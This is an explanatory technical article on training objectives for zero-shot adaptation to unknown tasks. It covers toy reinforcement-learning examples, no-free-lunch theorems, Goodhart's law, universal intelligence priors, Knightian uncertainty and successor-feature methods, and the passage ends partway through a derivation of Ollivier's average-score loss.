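# Objectives for zero-shot adaptation to unknown tasks: diversity measures, self-supervised tasks and open-ended evolution as proxies

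## What zero-shot adaptation to an unknown task means

Zero-shot adaptation is a trained system's ability to do a new task well on its first attempt, without further training on that task. The term comes from machine learning, where a "shot" is a practice try. This ability is useful because developers train a system once, at some expense, and then users find purposes for it that the developers didn't foresee, or the world changes. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has trained only on American roads and must now drive in Britain. Human drivers regularly make that switch, though they find it uncomfortable.

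Training adjusts a system to raise or lower a number, but nobody can compute the system's score on tasks that have not come up yet. Researchers therefore optimize a different number and hope that doing so also prepares the system for those tasks.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the precise work on this problem uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The system is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an action, and a new state follows, perhaps with randomness. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step.

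In the narrow sense, a *task* is a reward function in a given environment, so the same maze with a different reward function is a different task. More broadly, a task is any demand that a system can succeed or fail at meeting. Arguments about AI systems in the open world mostly require this broader sense.

Rewards arrive over time, so a policy needs a single overall score. The usual choice is a discounted sum, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted sum the agent can expect from that state onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run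 performance. For example, buying a train ticket has a low reward but a high value if the destination is worth reaching.

The *objective*, or training target, is the quantity that training raises or lowers. In ordinary reinforcement learning it is the expected discounted sum under the policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The $r$ in this formula is one particular reward function, and the designer has to choose it before training starts.

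### A hub and three rooms

A very small environment can show what goes wrong. An agent starts in a hub with three doors, and one move takes it into room A, B or C, where it stays. The hub gives no reward, and each room gives its own reward at every step the agent is inside. A task is then three numbers, $(r_A, r_B, r_C)$. For example, "reach A" is $(1, 0, 0)$ and "reach C" is $(0, 0, 1)$. A policy is also three numbers, the probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ of taking each door, which add up to 1.

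The value of the hub is $(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$ times the expected reward of the room. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that factor is 9. It is the same for every policy and every task, so it can go, which leaves a simple score:

$$\text{score} = p_A r_A + p_B r_B + p_C r_C$$

When the agent trains on "reach A", its score is just $p_A$. Two half-trained agents with probabilities $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.4)$ both score 0.6, but on "reach C" the first scores 0 and the second 0.4. A fully trained agent always goes to A, so it scores 0 on "reach C", which is worse than an untrained agent would do by choosing doors at random.

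Nobody told the agent that the task had changed, so suppose the policy now takes the three numbers as an input and is trained again, still only on $(1, 0, 0)$. The rules "go where the number is highest" and "always go to A" both earn a perfect score in training, so the objective does not favour either one. On $(0, 0, 1)$, however, the first rule scores 1 and the second scores 0. Which rule the agent learns depends on factors outside the objective, such as the design of its neural network and its initial weights. Neural networks often generalise in useful ways, so the agent may well learn the first rule, but the objective does not ensure that it will.

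Zero-shot adaptation also depends on how the task is described to the agent. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) points out that if the agent receives only a category label for each task, it may be impossible to generalise to categories absent from training. For example, an agent given "task 3" instead of $(0, 0, 1)$ has no way to connect that label with room C.

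### Zero practice and a little practice

Jeen's *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the zero-shot setting as one where the agent must generalise "with zero practice shots". Few-shot adaptation allows some practice, and the main approach to it is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn quickly. In a toy example used by Beck and colleagues, an agent trains on many goals placed around a circle and can then find a new goal at an unknown position within a handful of episodes (runs from start to finish). A standard algorithm starting from scratch might need hundreds of thousands of interactions with the environment.

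The three-room example shows how much a little practice helps. Suppose the task is "reach A", "reach B" or "reach C", and the agent is not told which but may practise twice. It tries A, then B, and if neither is rewarded, the task must be C. The agent therefore always succeeds on the attempt that is scored.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets the policy depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so a zero-shot agent may explore and correct itself during its first attempt. Any reward it loses while exploring counts against it, because its performance is measured on that attempt.

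How much thinking the agent may do is less settled. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) rule out further training, explicit planning and "substantial computation", though they admit that the last has no agreed limit. As a reference point, they propose *instant extraction*, which requires that the computation needed to produce a policy for the new task not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. Some methods that the field accepts as zero-shot fail this test because they search through stored policies. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games for AI agents, counts only moves that affect the game, not the reasoning between them (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). An agent could therefore plan for an hour before its first move without being penalised on ARC-AGI-3, even though this would break Di Ventura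 and colleagues' rule against explicit planning.

### Told and untold tasks

"Unknown task" covers two problems that people often conflate. Someone may tell the agent what the task is only after training, or the agent may have to work it out for itself.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning research mostly studies tasks that the agent is told. Ollivier (2025) states in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that the setting assumes a fully specified reward function at test time, such as a particular goal to reach or a quantity to maximise. The agent turns this function into a short code $z$ and runs the corresponding policy $\pi_z$, so the difficulty lies entirely in having a good policy ready.

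ARC-AGI-3 is a clear example of a task that the agent isn't told. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but the ARC Prize Foundation gives it neither instructions nor the objective. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of the games, in which small patterned tiles determine which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The agent has to infer this rule from the effects of its actions.

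In the three rooms, an agent that has learned to go where the number is highest can do a told task easily. If it is shown $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$, it goes to B. If the task is untold, the same agent must pick a door without knowing which room it is supposed to reach. Its scores on "reach A", "reach B" and "reach C" are $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, which add up to 1 whatever the policy, so every gain on one task is a loss on another. More training cannot help, but a window in each door would, because the agent could look inside before choosing. Good results on told tasks are therefore weak evidence about untold ones, where the agent also needs ways of finding out what to do. Many everyday tasks fall in between, because people say only part of what they want.

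### New tasks of a known kind, and new kinds of task

A task can be new to an agent even if the agent's designer could have anticipated it. Jeen gives the example of a smart thermostat trained to hold a room at 22°C. If it is then asked to hold the room at 18°C, the reward function has changed. If the target stays at 22°C but the device moves from a block of flats to an office, the environment has changed, because the building heats and cools differently. An engineer could have specified either change in advance. The same is true of Procgen, a suite of video games that generate their own levels, which Kirk and colleagues take as a typical case. The agent trains on 200 levels and then faces the full range, where the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

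*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) classifies generalisation by how much new situations differ from earlier ones. *Local* generalisation handles new instances from a known distribution, within a well-defined set of tasks. *Broad* generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen; the standard example is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The paper also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developer. The second kind is a harder test, because a developer who has foreseen a task can build in the preparation for it.

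For the agent in the hub, $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ is a task of a known kind, even if it never came up in training. "Reach C, but only if nobody else is in there" and "find the fourth door" are of a different kind, because no three numbers can express either of them. A designer who thought of tasks as triples of numbers would have left both out.

Meta-reinforcement learning does not remove this limit. Lehman and colleagues object that it only moves the designer's job from specifying one task to specifying a distribution of tasks, and that there is no reason to expect the resulting policy to cope with variants the designer failed to imagine. Their argument concerns what the training target guarantees, and a large network may still do better. The hard case is an outcome that nobody has thought of, so nobody can attach a probability to it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

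### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a quantity that people optimise because they cannot measure the one that matters. Proxies are common in machine learning, and they have a well-known weakness called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Marks normally track what students know, but when the stakes are high enough, some students cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge.

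In the three-room example, suppose the eventual task is $(0.6, 1, 0)$, so B is best, A is tolerable and C is worthless. The trainer does not know this and uses $(1, 0.8, 0)$ as a proxy. Training first steers the agent away from C and later shifts it from B to A.

| Stage of training | Probabilities of A, B, C | Score on the proxy | Score on the task that comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
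| Middle | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The early gains come from avoiding C, which the proxy ranks correctly. After that, the agent can raise its proxy score only by preferring A to B, and the proxy ranks those two in the wrong order.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small simulated environments. They paired a true reward function with proxies at various distances from it and optimised the proxies increasingly hard. The true score dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The pattern also appears in language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising against an imperfect learned model of human preferences can eventually lower performance as measured by a better model.

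When the tasks are unknown, nobody can measure performance on them during training, so nobody can see when further optimizing the proxy starts to make that performance worse. A teacher who distrusts an exam, by contrast, can talk to the students to find out what they have learned.

Researchers have nonetheless proposed several substitutes for the score they cannot compute. One is an assumed prior, a probability distribution over tasks that the designer makes up so that training can raise the average score under it. Another is worst-case regret, which needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a task and the score obtained, and training tries to shrink the largest such gap. Diversity measures quantify how much the behaviours, solutions or training tasks in a set differ, in the hope that a varied set will contain something useful. Self-supervised tasks, whose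 correct answers come from the data itself, let a system train before anyone has a request. Open-ended evolution has no fixed target and keeps producing new variants and new challenges, and only the variants that cope with the challenges persist.

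## Why the objective cannot be written down directly

A developer preparing a system for unknown tasks would like to maximise its average score on the tasks that will actually come. That objective takes one line:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{T} P(T)\, V_T(\pi)$$

Here $V_T(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ on task $T$, and $P(T)$ is the probability that $T$ comes up. Anyone who can specify a task can estimate $V_T(\pi)$ by running the policy on it. But nobody knows $P(T)$ or has a full list of the tasks to sum over.

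In the three-room example, the best policy depends on the missing term. Suppose the agent must reach A, B or C but isn't told which. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the best policy is always to go to A, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it is always to go to B. If the agent is told its task, one policy can be perfect on all three, so the probabilities matter less. They matter more when the network is too small, or the training too short, to master all three, because improving on one task then worsens performance on another.

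*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) makes the same point in general form for search algorithms, which look for good values of an unknown function. An algorithm's overall performance is the sum of its scores on all possible problems, each weighted by the problem's probability. Those probabilities depend on the world and cannot be inferred from the algorithm or its scores. The algorithm performs well overall only if it scores well on the probable problems, and studying the algorithm alone cannot establish that it does.

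### Giving every task the same weight

A developer with no idea which tasks will come might give them all the same weight. In the hub, the scores on the three untold tasks always add up to 1, so the objective equals 1/3 for every policy, good or bad.

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this result to learning from data. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learners by their errors on cases outside the training data, and finds that no learner has an advantage when all possible problems count equally. A small example is enough to show the argument. Suppose there are three points, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. One learner, "repeat", guesses the same label as the second point, and another, "flip", guesses the opposite.

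| Labels seen | "Repeat" guesses | Right if the labels are | "Flip" guesses | Right if the labels are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 000 | 1 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 011 | 0 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 111 | 0 | 110 |

Each learner is right on four of the eight possible labelings. The same is true of any other rule, because the first two labels always leave two possible labelings, and a guess is right on exactly one of them. All 16 rules for guessing the third label from the first two therefore have an average accuracy of 1/2 across the eight labelings.

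With more guesses, the learners succeed in different cases, but still equally often. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last.

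The theorem also applies to cross-validation, the common practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the learning method that predicts it best. Wolpert's "anti-cross-validation" chooses the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all problems with equal weights, the two perform equally well.

The result depends on scoring only unseen points, since otherwise a learner that remembered its training data would beat one that forgot it. It also depends on how mistakes are scored. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that the tie holds when a guess is scored only as right or wrong, but that some algorithms have an advantage under quadratic loss, where the penalty is the square of the error. In the three-point case, a learner that always guesses 1/2 has a penalty of 1/4 every time. One that guesses 0 or 1 has a penalty of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 1/2.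 The first learner does better because it hedges, not because it has learned anything from the labels.

### Is the world like that?

Equal weights are a strong assumption, although they sound neutral. They make the next label equally likely to be 0 or 1 even after a thousand 0s in a row. Past cases therefore carry no information about new ones, so all learners perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform average assumes that learning is impossible.

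Wolpert uses the uniform distribution over problems as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a claim about the real world. He argues that knowing the real world isn't uniform does not by itself tell anyone which algorithm to choose. He adds that algorithms also perform equally well when performance is averaged over all possible distributions $P$ instead of over all problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that weighting all distributions equally is no better justified than weighting all problems equally.

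They do keep a weaker claim, which needs no weights. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the table, "repeat" fails on 001 and "flip" succeeds. This is still a problem for the wished-for objective because no single learner is best in every situation, so the developer has to make assumptions about which situations will arise.

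There is also evidence that real problems have structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A trillion zeros have a very short program, because a loop can print them. A typical random string has no program much shorter than itself, and at most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections and ordinary tables, often to far below their original size. They also fed tables on matters such as airline delays to networks designed for photographs, treating each column as a pixel. The networks still generalised well enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on their error. Even untrained language models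 with random weights favoured simple sequences over complicated ones.

This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem makes general-purpose learners impossible. Real data and neural networks both tend towards simplicity, so one kind of network can do well on very different problems. But the argument doesn't give us $P(T)$. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and test cases that differ from its training data, and their argument concerns the former. British traffic is presumably as compressible as American traffic, but that doesn't help a car trained only on American traffic.

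### Giving simpler tasks more weight

If real problems tend to be simple, then perhaps simplicity can provide the missing weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal bias of this kind, with which an algorithm could succeed in "all interesting problem domains". The best-known version for agents is older. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they had to decide how much each environment should count. Equal weights were not an option, because there are infinitely many environments and any equal positive weight would add up to infinity. Their measure is

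$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The set $E$ contains every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment includes its rewards, so it is also a task. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$ in bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

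Legg and Hutter motivate the weights with a typical question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everyone answers 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and the measure rewards agents that make the same kind of choice. It gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, since chess is only one environment among a great many. The theoretical agent AIXI, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights, gets the highest possible score.

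This scheme is attractive for unknown tasks because a task counts even if nobody has thought of it. For example, the sum already includes hubs with four doors and hubs with four thousand. One drawback is that no program can compute $K$ in general, so developers could train only on an approximation.

A preference for simplicity can also turn out badly in a particular case. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this with the example of a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but on the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Wolpert objects more fundamentally that anyone who defends simplicity in this way has assumed a particular prior and then shown that some algorithms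 do better under it, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the formal theory, the language is a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, called the *reference machine*. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator attached, so changing the machine changes $K$ by at most the length of the translator. This does little harm to pure prediction, because it adds at most a fixed number of errors, which become negligible over a long enough run of data.

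The choice of reference machine can be disastrous for agents that act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". They start with any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They then describe a trap, an environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then pick a reference machine on which the trap has a very short program, so that the trap gets most of the prior's weight.

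An agent with these weights has good reason to follow the policy. Suppose that the trap gets about 99% of the weight and everything else shares the remaining 1%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.01, and the agent will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Experience doesn't change this, because the trap looks exactly like the ordinary mixture to an agent that never departs, so it never sees evidence that would lower the trap's weight.

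Leike and Hutter apply this to a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 per bit. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior can stay with that policy indefinitely, although guessing by coin flip would earn an average of 1/2.

A bad agent can therefore get an excellent score if the reference machine suits it. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the agent's lifetime is finite, some machine makes the policy exactly optimal. Conversely, an AIXI agent built with one reference machine can score close to the minimum when evaluated with another.

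Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring the machine to be close to a standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard. Closeness is also a weak safeguard, because a machine whose trap keeps the agent on its policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 needs at most 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs.

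More exploration can free an agent from a bad prior, because an agent that sometimes departs from its policy will find out that the trap it expected isn't there. Leike and Hutter warn that the known method requires a great deal of exploration, including actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The problem is worse in the zero-shot setting, because the agent is judged on its first attempt and has little time to correct its initial assumptions.

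### Letting researchers choose the tasks

Meta-learning researchers take a more practical route and build the distribution of training tasks themselves. Eysenbach and Gupta (2020), in *Unsupervised meta-learning*, see this as the latest step in a long history of automation. Researchers once hand-designed the features a system should look for in its data. Later they tuned the learning procedures instead, and now many "spend their days manually constructing task distributions".

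In one of Eysenbach and Gupta's examples, a self-driving car has to suit different passengers, and the tasks differ in how much weight they give to smoothness, safety and efficiency. A researcher can define $P(T)$ by drawing thousands of such tasks at random, but this distribution is the researcher's guess about what passengers will want. No mixture of the three weights can express some requests, such as a passenger asking the car to follow a friend to an address that only the friend knows.

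Eysenbach and Gupta also point out that without such prior knowledge, tuning a learning procedure to learn some tasks faster often makes it learn others more slowly. They propose that the system make up its own tasks, from unlabelled data or by exploring an environment without rewards, and try to minimise its worst-case regret. This removes much of the manual work, but they acknowledge that it still assumes future tasks will concern the same images or the same environment that the system practised on.

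Lehman and colleagues object to what the training rewards, even when it works perfectly. New tasks usually come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the agent has seen many similar ones. An ideal agent therefore takes a few actions to find out which kind of task it faces, then carries out a solution it already knows. The agent that tried room A, then room B, and concluded that the task must be "reach C" did exactly this. If the reward had been behind a fourth door that the designer overlooked, the agent would still have concluded "reach C" and walked into an empty room, because its training had only required it to recognise three tasks.

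### Tasks that have no probability

All of these approaches assume that $P(T)$ exists but is hard to know. Lehman and colleagues doubt that it always exists. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated *risk*, where people can measure the chances, as with a die roll, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot. As an example of uncertainty, Lehman and colleagues quote John Kay and Mervyn King on the invention of the wheel. Before the wheel existed, nobody could discuss the probability that someone would invent it, because identifying the event would have meant inventing the wheel. The sum in the formula for $J(\pi)$ has no term for such a task, which is a worse problem than a term with an unknown weight.

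Lehman and colleagues call the standard approach to unknown tasks *anticipate-and-train*. Developers collect a wide range of problems, add others they can imagine, train a single policy on all of them, and release it into a changing world. When testers find failures, the developers train on those too, which is another round of anticipation. Lehman and colleagues favour *diversify-and-filter*, an alternative inspired by biological evolution.

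They also make the stronger claim that preparing for the listed risks can leave a system *more* fragile when something else happens. A task that isn't on the list has a weight of zero in the objective, so even the slightest gain on the listed tasks improves the score, however much performance on the unlisted task falls. An aircraft that carries only enough fuel for its planned route has a small advantage when flights go to plan, but is in danger if it has to fly further. A robot may learn to finish its task slightly faster by straining its motors, because the damage only adds up after the training episode has ended. In the hub, training on "reach A" alone left the agent worse at "reach C" than choosing at random.

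Lehman and colleagues cite the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 as a historical example. Financial models assumed that large numbers of risky loans would not default together, and lenders and investors optimised as if this were true.

These examples show that the effect is possible, but not that it is common. Lehman and colleagues illustrate it with a schematic drawing but don't measure it. Training on listed tasks often improves performance on unlisted ones instead, because both need the same abilities. The danger arises when further gains on the listed tasks depend on something that is true only of those tasks.

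Lehman and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect neural networks to generalise sensibly to situations far from their training data. In their example, an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and its network's boundary between the two groups works well within the training data. When the agent finds a species it has never seen, perhaps one that evolved only recently, the network still classifies it by the side of the boundary on which it falls. A sensible forager would leave the new mushroom alone, even if it combined features of several edible species.

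### The case for using probabilities anyway

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty as probabilities and updates them on evidence, can explain the forager's caution without any new concept. Suppose that eating an edible mushroom is worth 1 and eating a deadly one is worth −1,000. Eating is then worthwhile only if the chance of death is below about 1 in 1,000. A forager who thinks there is even a 1% chance that an unfamiliar species is deadly should refuse it, because the expected value of eating it is about −9. On this view, the network made its mistake because it was too confident, not because it used probabilities.

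Lehman and colleagues reply that methods for measuring a network's confidence can miss small differences that matter a lot, and that noticing that a situation is new isn't enough to determine what to do. The mushroom is an easy case because everyone knows what the worst outcome is and walking away is safe. A car that meets a strange object at high speed may have no safe option. Its designer could set aside 1% for "something I haven't thought of", but calculating an expected value also requires a score for each action in that case, and nobody can say what those scores would be.

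The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. In a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, he wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Someone who will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is acting as if the chance of rain were 30%, even if they have never thought about it. Similarly, developers who release an agent that always goes to room A are acting as if A were at least as likely to be the right room as B or C, so they have an implicit $P(T)$ even if they refuse to write one down.

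Lehman and colleagues respond by asking on what basis a caveman could estimate the year someone would invent the graphics processor. The word "conceivable" matters because they worry about events that nobody has conceived of. Friedman's argument also infers probabilities from choices, so it can reveal what a developer has implicitly assumed, but it doesn't help one who is still deciding what to assume.

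Lehman and colleagues object that Bayesian methods require someone to define the space of possible hypotheses in advance. Legg and Hutter's space contains every environment that a computer could simulate, so worlds with wheels and graphics processors have positive weight even if a caveman never imagined them. The claim that unforeseen events cannot have probabilities is therefore too strong. But these probabilities are impossible to compute and depend on the reference machine, so a developer cannot look them up to decide which tasks to train on.

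The most practical reply is that the future may resemble the past closely enough. Lehman and colleagues concede much of this, calling it an "incredible scientific and philosophical discovery" that large networks trained on very broad data can handle so much of what people ask of them. They accept that many everyday uses may not require a special ability to handle the unforeseen. They also say that the failures of current models keep changing. One of their examples was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the training data, which models had already begun to solve by the time they published in January 2025. Only experiments on tasks that a system's developers did not have in mind when they trained it can show how far it can exceed what its training objective guarantees.

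## Assuming a set of tasks and optimising for the average or the worst case

A developer who doesn't know the task distribution $P(T)$ can assume one and train for the highest average score under it. The developer can also specify the possible tasks without giving them probabilities, and train for the task on which the system falls furthest short. A computer can estimate either objective, but its usefulness depends on how well the assumed tasks match the ones the system later faces.

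Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning has worked out the averaging approach in most detail, for tasks that someone tells the agent.

### From a reward function to a policy

A zero-shot reinforcement learning system trains on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, but no reward. It learns a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each value of a code $z$, which is a short list of numbers. When a user later supplies a reward function $r$, a quick calculation $\Phi$ converts it into a code $z = \Phi(r)$, and the agent follows $\pi_z$ without further training. Researchers call such a system a *behavioural foundation model*.

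Ollivier points out that with unlimited computing power, a developer could compute the best policy for every reward function in advance and use the reward function itself as the code. Realistic environments have far too many states for that. With a short code, many reward functions share a code and therefore a policy, so the developer must decide which ones to group together.

The usual method describes each state $s$ by a few numbers called *features*, $\varphi(s)$, and approximates the reward by a weighted sum of them, $\varphi(s)^\top z$. The weights $z$ are the code. Suppose room A has food, room B has light and room C has both, so their features are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. If the user values food at 2 and light at −1, then $z = (2, -1)$, and the rooms give rewards of 2, −1 and 1 per step.

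*Successor features* are the discounted sum of the features that an agent can expect to encounter under a policy:

$$\psi^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\right]$$

Here the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy that goes from the hub to room C has successor features $(9, 9)$, and the one that goes to room A has $(9, 0)$. Multiplying these by the weights gives values of 9 for C and 18 for A, so the agent can compare the two policies on a new task without running either. *Universal* successor features come from a single network that estimates $\psi(s, a, z)$ for every policy $\pi_z$. In each state, $\pi_z$ takes the action with the highest $\psi(s, a, z)^\top z$.

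To find $z$, the system usually takes a sample of states with their rewards and fits the weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared error of the predicted rewards. If the features can reproduce the reward function exactly and the earlier training was perfect, the resulting policy is optimal. Otherwise, it can be the worst possible policy. For example, the task "anywhere but C" has rewards $(1, 1, 0)$. Least squares gives weights of 1/3 for food and 1/3 for light, which predict rewards of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent goes to C, the only room without a reward. The task "reach C" has the same code, so no policy for that code can do well on both tasks.

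Good features are therefore essential. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning them together with their successor features. Their *forward-backward* method starts from the *successor measure*, which gives the discounted time that an agent will spend in each future state. Multiplying those times by the rewards and adding up the results gives the value of the policy. Since a table of the times for every policy would be enormous, the method approximates them with two networks:

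$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')$$

$M$ measures the time spent in $s'$ relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data. As Jeen explains, the forward network $F$ summarises where the agent will go from $s$, and the backward network $B$ summarises the routes by which it could arrive at $s'$. Given a reward function, the system averages $r(s')B(s')$ over the data to get $z$, and the policy takes the action with the highest $F(s, a, z)^\top z$. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the approximation is exact for every $z$, this gives the optimal policy for every reward function. With a short code, the approximation is usually inexact, and the error harms performance more on some reward functions than on others.

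Training is also circular, because $F$ describes what the policies do while the policies are defined by $F$. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step variant that avoids this circularity by learning the forward network for the behaviour already in the data and then deriving a policy for each $z$ from that network.

### The average score as a training objective

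Neither method directly maximises the average score by which researchers later judge it. Ollivier shows how to do so, given an assumed prior $\beta$ over reward functions. The loss, a quantity that training lowers, is minus the average score:

$$\ell_\beta(\Phi, \pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0)\right]$$

To compute it, one would draw a reward function $r$ from the prior and a starting state $s_0$, convert $r$ into its code, and measure how well the policy for that code does on $r$. Ollivier considers three main kinds of prior, chosen to assume as little as possible about the tasks:

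- A *white-noise* prior gives every state an independent random reward from a bell curve, so the reward in one state carries no information about its neighbours.
- A *Dirichlet* prior favours reward functions that change little from one state to the next. It makes $r$ less probable as the average of $(r(s_t) - r(s_{t+1}))^2$ over the recorded transitions grows, with a small additional penalty on the size of the rewards.
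- A *sparse* prior puts a reward in one randomly chosen state, or in several with random weights, and none elsewhere.

White noise resembles the equal weights of the no-free-lunch theorem, under which learning from past cases is useless. This is less of a problem here because the user tells the agent its reward function. The agent still has to learn how to reach the rewarding states, but it can do so even if the rewards have no pattern, because the environment has structure.

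Ollivier first considers a fixed code $z$, for which the policy $\pi_z$ should be optimal for the mean reward given $z$. This is because a policy's score is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average score over several reward functions equals its score on their average. For example, if $(1, 0.4, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4, 0.9)$ are equally likely and share a code, their mean is $(0.5, 0.4, 0.45)$, and the best policy for this code is always to go to A.

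Optimising for the average can favour a gamble over a safer policy. Going to A scores 1 on one task and 0 on the other, so its average of 0.5 beats going to B, which scores 0.4 on both. Ollivier considers penalising variance between tasks, which under white noise amounts to rewarding policies that spread their time over more states, but finds no obvious way to turn this into a training method based on successor features.

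The next step is to choose the features. White noise has a separate random number for every state, so drawing whole reward functions from it is impractical in a large environment and impossible in a continuous one. Ollivier's Theorem 6 avoids this for white noise, the Dirichlet prior and other Gaussian priors, which are those built from bell curves. For them, if the code comes from the matching form of least squares, the mean reward given $z$ is simply $\varphi(s)^\top z$. The loss becomes

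$$\ell_\beta = -\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sum_s d_{\pi_z}(s)\; \varphi(s)^\top z\right] \Big/ (1-\gamma)$$

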